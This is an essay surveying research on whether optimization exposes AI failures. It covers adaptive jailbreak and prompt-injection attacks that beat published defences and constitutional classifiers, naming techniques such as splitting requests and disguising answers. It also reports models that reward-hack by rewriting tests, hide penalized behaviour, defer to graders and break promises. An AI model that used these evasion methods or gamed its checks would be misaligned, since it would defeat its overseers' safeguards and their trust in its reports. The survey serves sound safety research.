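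Long use by billions of people and long study by experts had not exposed these weaknesses. But defenders found them in time to act, and replacements were available because cryptographers had prepared the newer standards years earlier in case quantum computers broke the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. Replacing an algorithm everywhere takes much longer than patching a browser, and a replacement can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If any of the weak methods encrypt data, the eavesdropper may be able to read those messages later.

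## Tests in which attackers adapt to the defence

Premise 3 of the security mindset argument is that optimization pressure exposes failures that ordinary use does not. Researchers have tested this premise on image classifiers, Go programs and language models by comparing known attacks with attacks adapted to the defence.

### Early results from images and Go

The first such tests were on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, which an attacker uses to find small changes to an image that will push the classifier towards an error. These defences did not remove the errors. The researchers found other ways to estimate the gradient and broke six of the seven defences completely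 and the seventh partly.

Designers then began to try adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. But in 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences whose designers had run such tests. Designers have little reason to keep attacking their own defences after the first few attacks fail.

Go programs were a harder test for attackers, because the best ones already played far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games without playing Go well. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surround it, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

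*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first trained KataGo on hand-built positions that contained the trap. The second alternated between training an attacker to find new tricks and training KataGo to resist them. The third used a different type of neural network. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

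The repaired Go programs had been trained on many examples of the trap and still lost to new versions of it. This counts against Stuart Armstrong's hope that a system could learn the general rule behind its patches. A vague objective can't explain the failure, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. The attackers could, however, practise against a fixed copy of the program for as long as they liked, an advantage that people attacking a commercial chatbot lack.

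### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the lesson from images to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against old attack prompts or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence.

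The team used four kinds of search. Each generates attacks, scores their results and uses the best attacks to generate better ones.

- A gradient-based search uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes of wording would help. It is unreliable for text, because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
- A search by reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
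- An evolutionary search asks a language model to produce variations on the most successful attacks so far.
- Human attackers took part through an online contest with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the team chose the automated search that seemed most likely to succeed.

| Defence | How it works | Search | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Evolutionary | Above 95% |
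| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Evolutionary | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically tuned safety instruction | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injections | Evolutionary | 96% |
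| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Evolutionary | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret dummy task | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time without the user's request and compares the actions | Evolutionary | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

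The fixed attacks had succeeded much less often. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, they succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

The attacks succeeded by violating each defence's assumptions. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so successful attacks presented the malicious action as a necessary step in that task. Detectors look for text that seems hostile, so the attacks looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless notes. MELON runs the model a second time and relies on the attacker not knowing this. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a description of MELON, it soon produced attacks that behaved differently in the two runs.

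The three defences that rely on training failed because training on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection against new ones, a problem already known from work on image classifiers. Those classifiers became substantially harder to attack only when each training step included a new search for the strongest attack on the current model, and even then they resisted only the kinds of attack included in the search.

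People still did better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 per cent and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contestants' successful attacks included 265 on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of contestants succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues state several limits. They tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also let the search see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They tested the defences on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors stop some unskilled attackers. Most of the twelve defences were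 research designs or small detectors, whereas a leading company would normally protect its model with several safeguards.

### How much of the gap comes from extra tries

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed test allows, which raises the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from one try to the next. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared first attempts with longer campaigns. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking language model read the defending model's replies and changed its approach over up to 15 rounds. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds.

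The first attempt succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time. Over 15 rounds the success rate rose to between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent, depending on the defending model. If each round were an independent repeat of the first, with a success rate of no more than 1 per cent, at least one of the 15 would succeed up to about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.14). Repetition could therefore explain much of the rise, though probably not all of it. Whether the rise comes from repetition or adaptation matters little to a defender unless something limits the number of tries.

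The averages also hid particular weaknesses. Attacks succeeded 8.3 per cent of the time overall against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Claude and only 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. An attacker who knew this would use that scenario every time against Claude. Using three attacking models instead of the best single one uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks, so a developer who tests with only one will miss many.

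Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, partly because the methods compared are given different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one. With the new method they generated 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the most promising one, but with the older method they generated a single response to each request. A model that gives a harmful response 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of giving at least one in 392 tries.

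Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, using a setting that makes its responses more random. They collected 50 responses to each request, and for 83 per cent of the requests at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with roughly 50 tries each, and the best had reached 88 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the 17 methods had done worse than repeating the plain requests.

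Some test requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues' list included ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones looks less safe on this test, even though those answers break no rules.

Errors by the judge, which is usually another language model, distort the rates too. If an attack succeeds with probability α, and the judge recognizes a fraction T of the successes and wrongly counts a fraction F of the failures as successes, the measured rate averages Tα + F(1 − α). Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. If the judge has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 on the first model, and T = 0.76 and F = 0.16 on the second, the measured rates average 60 per cent and 46 per cent. The second model looks much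 safer, even though the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both.

These problems weaken rankings of models and of attack methods. They cast much less doubt on the weaknesses found in the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and a confirmed attack shows that a weakness exists whatever the success rate. The size of the jump from 1 per cent to above 95 per cent is harder to interpret, because the fixed test gave each attack one chance and the search had many, so the jump reflects both more attempts and better ones.

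### What repair does to the cost of an attack

A defence can fail eventually and still be worth having if it makes attacks much harder. The best-known evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested the safeguards of leading AI companies since 2023. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. It also compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system. On the later one, experts had to invent a new jailbreak and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

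The comparison covers only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily, and simple, widely available attacks still worked on some other recent systems. UK AISI's testers also sometimes had help that outsiders lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI let them read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections so they could test the others separately. An equally skilled outsider may therefore need much longer than seven hours.

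More capable models did not automatically resist attacks better. Across the models in a public attack contest, a standard measure of capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of UK AISI's red team, attributes improvements in robustness to investment in safeguards. Both points count against relying on Quintin Pope's observation that larger networks tend to be more robust, at least against deliberate attacks.

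Results from 2026 don't show the expert time needed to find a jailbreak continuing to rise. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of specialised chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to Penligent. OpenAI patched the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

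A fixed test of a GPT-5.6 model gave a more reassuring result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of which they had adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and did not change any of them in response to the model's answers. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. In July 2026 they found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

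There are more than 100 million possible combinations. By the rule of three, even if 1,000 random draws produce no successes, about 300,000 combinations could still work. The two sets of GPT-5.6 results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had fixed some jailbreaks between the tests and UK AISI tested long tasks with tools, while Timm and colleagues tested only chat. But the contrast is what one would expect if premise 3 is true, and Timm and colleagues call their test a minimum standard that can't certify a model as secure.

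Their judge may also have undercounted successes, since it missed 23.6 per cent of them in a check against human labels. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76 per cent, barely enough to count as universal.

Low-effort tests seem useful for finding a model's weak points. In xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two current models where the team found universal jailbreaks, random combinations did best in largely the same subjects as the expert's. The expert's combinations succeeded far more often. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones.

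OpenAI's next model, Astra, provides better evidence that training on attacks can protect against new ones. It refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates on fixed jailbreak tests, each of which took half its prompts from an attacking program that had supplied none of the training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that were quite different from those in its training.

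This is close to the test Armstrong's proposal called for, and Astra did much better on it than the repaired Go programs did on theirs. On a collection of 1,810 prompt injections from outside contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was still 8.5 per cent for Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were not designed against Astra, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better.

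### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a safeguard that people attacked, repaired and attacked again. The safeguard, called constitutional classifiers, uses separate models to check what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. Anthropic trains these models on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. To cover a new danger, developers can change the rules and generate new examples instead of blocking one prompt at a time.

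Anthropic tested the first version of its classifiers with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, including some it had designed to get past classifiers. The success rate fell from 86 per cent without the classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them, so about 440 prompts still worked. Anthropic then offered the public rewards for breaking the system. According to UK AISI's later count, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking it and found one fully successful universal jailbreak.

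Anthropic reports that the first version of the protection increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. Further testing exposed two broad weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer in harmless-sounding terms. Some of these attacks made the model much less useful to the attacker, lowering its score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. The loss varied between jailbreaks, so an attacker might find one that reduces the model's performance less.

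Both kinds of attack exploited the fact that requests and answers were checked separately, so Anthropic built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that produced it. This cut the number of successful attacks by more than half but needed 50 per cent more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic first screened every conversation with a quick check of the model's internal activity and sent only suspicious ones to the stronger classifiers. The complete system increases computing by about 1 per cent and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests during a month of real use.

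*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that red-teamers found one high-risk weakness in its new system and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. It defines a high-risk weakness as an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer counts as useful if it scores at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at the old rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have about a 63 per cent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The direct comparison, in which the new classifier more than halved successful attacks, is stronger evidence.

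In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first automated attack to beat constitutional classifiers. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the queries cost about $330, and Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for its public bounty. The attack also beat a classifier that protects OpenAI's GPT-5. But that figure excludes the months of research behind the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help.

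The attack on Anthropic's system also took 660,000 queries, many of which the classifiers flagged, and the testers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company flagged half the queries and banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, because improving the classifier alone may not stop this kind of search.

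In Roger Schell's account of the tiger teams, attackers could practise on their own copies of the software, but someone attacking a hosted AI model has to search on the developer's computers, where failed attempts leave a record. Developers lose this advantage when they release a model's weights, because anyone with the weights can practise in private, undo the model's training to refuse and switch off any separate monitors.

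### Which attackers a higher cost stops

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's aim as keeping jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and using monitoring to catch those that succeed. Anthropic does not claim that it can stop every jailbreak. The US government had just ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, apparently because of a jailbreak. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, had exposed only minor, already known flaws, and gave no more help than other public models did.

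The dispute shows why some jailbreaks are hard to patch. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had reviewed the government's evidence. Fable 5 had refused to review insecure code for security problems but repaired it when asked, and the testers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and said that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Requests related to biological weapons are easier to block when they have few legitimate uses.

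Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on what the attacker expects to gain. If expert time costs $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours instead of 10 minutes costs $1,400 instead of about $33. That would stop a fraudster who expects to make $500, but not a gang that expects $100,000 from a cyberattack. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share or sell it, so later users may pay almost nothing until the developer finds and fixes it. Quick detection can therefore matter as much as a high initial cost.

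Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that it cost more than a hundred times as much for the best-protected models as for the worst-protected. If all these models can help with an attack, the attacker only has to pay to jailbreak the cheapest one. Strong safeguards on one model make the most difference when that model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

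That advantage is temporary. UK AISI says strong safeguards create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It cites estimates that openly released models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Defenders could use that time to fix software against cyberattacks, but a few months may be too short to build up vaccines and other protection against biological weapons.

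Making attacks more expensive works best against harms that resemble card fraud. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a single success may be too many, and a determined group would readily pay $1,400. Skill may be a larger obstacle than money for such a group, since UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours. A jailbreak that makes the model's scientific advice unreliable is also less useful to someone who can't spot the mistakes. A well-funded government can overcome all these obstacles, but it may have its own experts and little need for the jailbreak.

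Expert hours are also an unstable measure of how hard a safeguard is to break, because AI systems can now do part of the search for attacks. A safeguard that takes a person seven hours to break may take a future model a few minutes. Developers would need to repeat the measurement with each new generation of attacking models. Deterrence also works only on attackers who weigh the effort required, so it does not work on a training algorithm.

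## Experiments in which training exploits gaps in the objective

Experiments on ordinary training, where nobody is attacking the model, can test Quintin Pope's objection that the training algorithm does not search for flaws as an attacker would. If training alone drives a model into cases that its developers never tested, premise 3 holds even when every user is friendly.

### A score that stops tracking quality

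A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers tends to be accurate on answers like the ones they compared. If developers train a language model too hard to maximize the reward model's score, its answers can get worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model for a proxy's score and recorded the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

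The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the starting model was. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9.

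If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward over the starting model follows these formulas:

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects the benefit of optimizing, and β reflects the damage that builds up with distance. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 answers and gives a gain of 1.25. Picking from 60,000 answers lowers the gain to about 1.16, although the winning answer's proxy score is higher. Picking from only 16 gives 0.99, about four-fifths of the maximum.

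For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this is d = e, or about 2.7, and the gain is about 1.36. The gain falls back to zero at about d = 7.4, and further training leaves the model worse than when it started. These coefficients are invented, but the formulas predict well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

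Random noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the score would, on average, still be a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. This is the mechanism that premise 3 describes, and here it occurs without an opponent.

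Other results favor testing and patching. The damage grew smoothly, and β shrank as reward models got larger, so developers could forecast how much optimization a given reward model would withstand. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, did no better than stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons during training and building a new reward model from them, a form of test-and-patch. If k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, the formula becomes R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high, so with four reward models the best gain in the example rises from 1.36 to about 5.4. This result is calculated rather than experimental. It assumes that every new reward model works as well as the first,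 and the formula must fail if k is too large.

### What later studies confirm and revise

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Models trained this way tend to write longer answers, so the researchers tried to patch this known exploit by adding a correction for length. The correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

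In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that the number of comparisons limits the gain in true reward in a simplified model of training. The gain can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt.

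Optimization therefore helps until K reaches roughly log(pM). Beyond that, more optimization brings no benefit and may make the answers worse. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3. The best possible gain grows with the square root of the limit, so doubling that gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

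In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, this law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing how good they are, so it does not rule out larger gains from fresh comparisons aimed at the model's latest mistakes, as in the calculation with k reward models.

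Gao and colleagues warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their scaling laws might fail for models that could. Most of the relevant experiments since 2025 have used these stronger models.

### Models that learn to cheat their tests

Developers now do much of their training on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Giving a long or confident answer does not help a model pass these checks, but a model that can edit files may be able to tamper with the checking program.

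*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, including one that allowed tampering with the reward and one that relied on the model's self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tracks models through training on coding tasks where they could rewrite the tests. Early in training, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They went back to solving the tasks honestly for a while, then tried rewriting the tests again and succeeded. A developer who checked during the honest period could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away.

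The simplest patch for cheating is to tell the model not to cheat. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned during training to replace the function that ran its tests with one that always reported success. It used this trick to submit wrong solutions in 49.8 per cent of its responses, and in 53.6 per cent when an instruction explicitly prohibited cheating.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking learned in the training of production models led to other kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a smaller example. A model that had learned only to game coding tasks became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell people what they wanted to hear. This spread from coding to sycophancy sped up once the model had little left to gain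 from its coding exploits.

Released models also cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists several reports by outside testers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's o3 reward hacking, and Palisade Research saw similar behaviour from o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 when it had them play chess.

### Learning what the grader wants

If a model has learned a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, developers can block that trick. But if it has learned to work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards, it can look for another trick when one is blocked. Ordinary tests can't easily tell these cases apart. Nor can they distinguish a model that tries to satisfy the grader from one that tries to do what the developer wants, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

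*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developer prefers single ones. The other copy learned the opposite. If each copy then used the quotation marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was deferring to the grader. The documents had to give the grader and the developer opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed that the others shared it.

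To check the method, the team trained each model to please the grader, the developer or the users, then tested whether the method could identify which. It mostly succeeded. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Deference to the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early version to the late one. The growth was clear in two of the team's four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. Results changed much less when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against the company's leadership.

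In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

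The difference the belief made grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version behaved in much the same way when deciding whether to falsify reports to regulators.

The late version had already been breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The dishonesty was therefore easy to remove, which could be good news, but the resulting honesty depended on what the model believed its grader was checking. A developer who trains such a model not to break promises may teach it only that the grader now checks for broken promises. Højmark and colleagues cite some early support for this worry from previous work, in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

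The size of the effect varies between models. Separate reward-hacking training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One negative result on another model does not overturn the o3 findings, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always lead a model to defer to its grader.

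Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from finished models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same test software.

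### How a trait nobody rewarded can spread

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how a trait's average value changes under selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. In the equation's simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, divided by the average factor. A trait therefore spreads if it is more common in the answers that training favours, even if it does not contribute to the reward.

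Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers show some unwanted trait, and each update multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.5. The share rises to about 14 per cent after one update and about 87 per cent after ten. These numbers are invented, but Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the changes in language models they trained.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, takes a similar approach and predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, if total computing stays the same. To see why, suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each update multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. A trick that works on one kind of task gets ten updates, raising its odds by about 10 per cent, while a strategy that works on every kind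 gets all 1,000, multiplying its odds by about 21,000.

Working out what the grader wants is a strategy that works in almost every environment, and *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that enough variety in the training environments can make such a strategy dominant even if it starts out very rare. This is a problem for test-and-patch, because adding new environments is a natural way to repair a model that cheats in the old ones. But honestly trying to do the task also works almost everywhere, provided that the graders reward it, so variety can favour that strategy too.

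### Which repairs carry over

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a visible sign of bad behaviour can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

Penalizing the cheating itself has worked better. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes coding tasks on which researchers can compute the true reward separately from the one used in training. They subtracted a fixed amount from the training reward whenever they detected reward hacking. The true reward recovered and kept rising, so the model evidently hadn't just switched to an exploit that the detector missed. The penalty also cut the rate of hacking from 0.38 to 0.15 on one outside set of programming problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. The repair therefore carried over to new problems, though these may not have involved new kinds of exploit.

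The same researchers tried removing every example of cheating from the material the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began. Hacking then stayed near zero for the whole run. Both repairs work only if someone can recognize the cheating, so they offer little help against an exploit the developers have never thought of.

*From Rebound to Remedy* reports another repair, which uses the model's internal activity to detect when it is taking a shortcut and reduces the credit those answers get in training. This suppressed the hacking in the setting where the researchers had already studied the exploit, so it was a test against a known fault. The regularization method in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* constrains how training may change the model. It suppressed the fake test function without relying on detecting exploits, which is better evidence of a general repair, although it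 covers only one exploit.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing* comes closer to a test on new exploits. Its method trains one model to find answers that fool a reward model and a second to detect them. Detectors trained in one domain, such as coding, also helped suppress exploitation in domains they had never seen examples from, so they must have learned something that different exploits have in common.

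Developers can also leave the exploit in place and tell the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable, for example because it helps them find and patch holes in their environments. This method is called inoculation prompting. Because the model has permission to cheat, training should be less likely to make it disobedient elsewhere. The method succeeds if no new misbehaviour appears, but Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable habits behind. In *Countdown-Code*, it also preserved less of the model's honest performance than the penalties or the cleaned examples did.

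Telling a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour seems to prevent wider misbehaviour only when the message is part of the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried teaching the message through about 56,000 invented documents, but reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour.

The most hopeful results come from training good behaviour directly. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. This training used situations from fields including health, law and engineering in which the model was under pressure to abandon the trait. The model improved on dozens of evaluations, including ones for reward hacking and deception. These evaluations tested cases outside the training data, where Stuart Armstrong's proposal to learn the rule behind the patches would also have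 to work.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) obtained the same main results with gpt-oss-20b, using their own data. The trained model also resisted prompts meant to push it into a harmful role. On other models the improvement was much weaker, perhaps because their synthetic data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

Lower rates of reward hacking in a developer's own tests are weaker evidence of alignment when the model acts to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model may do well on an alignment evaluation because it has worked out what the evaluation rewards. Tests by outsiders help only if the model can't recognize and satisfy those graders too.

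A different approach is to repair the environment. Most environments compute the reward from the state at the end of a task, and an agent may be able to earn it by editing the tests or reporting a check it never ran. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes giving a reward only when evidence that the agent cannot write shows that it met every requirement, including requirements about how it did the work. A separate verifier with no network connection checks this evidence.

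This resembles Yudkowsky's example of hashing passwords, because it removes the assumption that the agent will leave the evidence alone. It could stop forms of tampering that nobody has listed, but it would not help if the list of requirements omits something people care about. It also assumes that the agent can't write to the record, and people need to test that assumption by trying to forge a record.

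### How far training resembles an attacker

The curves Gao and colleagues measured support Pope's view that a training method's failure rate stays stable. The same amount of optimization against the same kind of reward model does about the same damage each time, so the researchers could predict it.

But a developer who measures a low failure rate and then trains the model for longer can't assume that the rate still applies. In the reinforcement learning example, moving from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 takes the model from its best performance back to where it started, with the same reward model and no adversary. Across the versions of o3, which came from a single run, the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader on whether it broke a promise grew almost fivefold.

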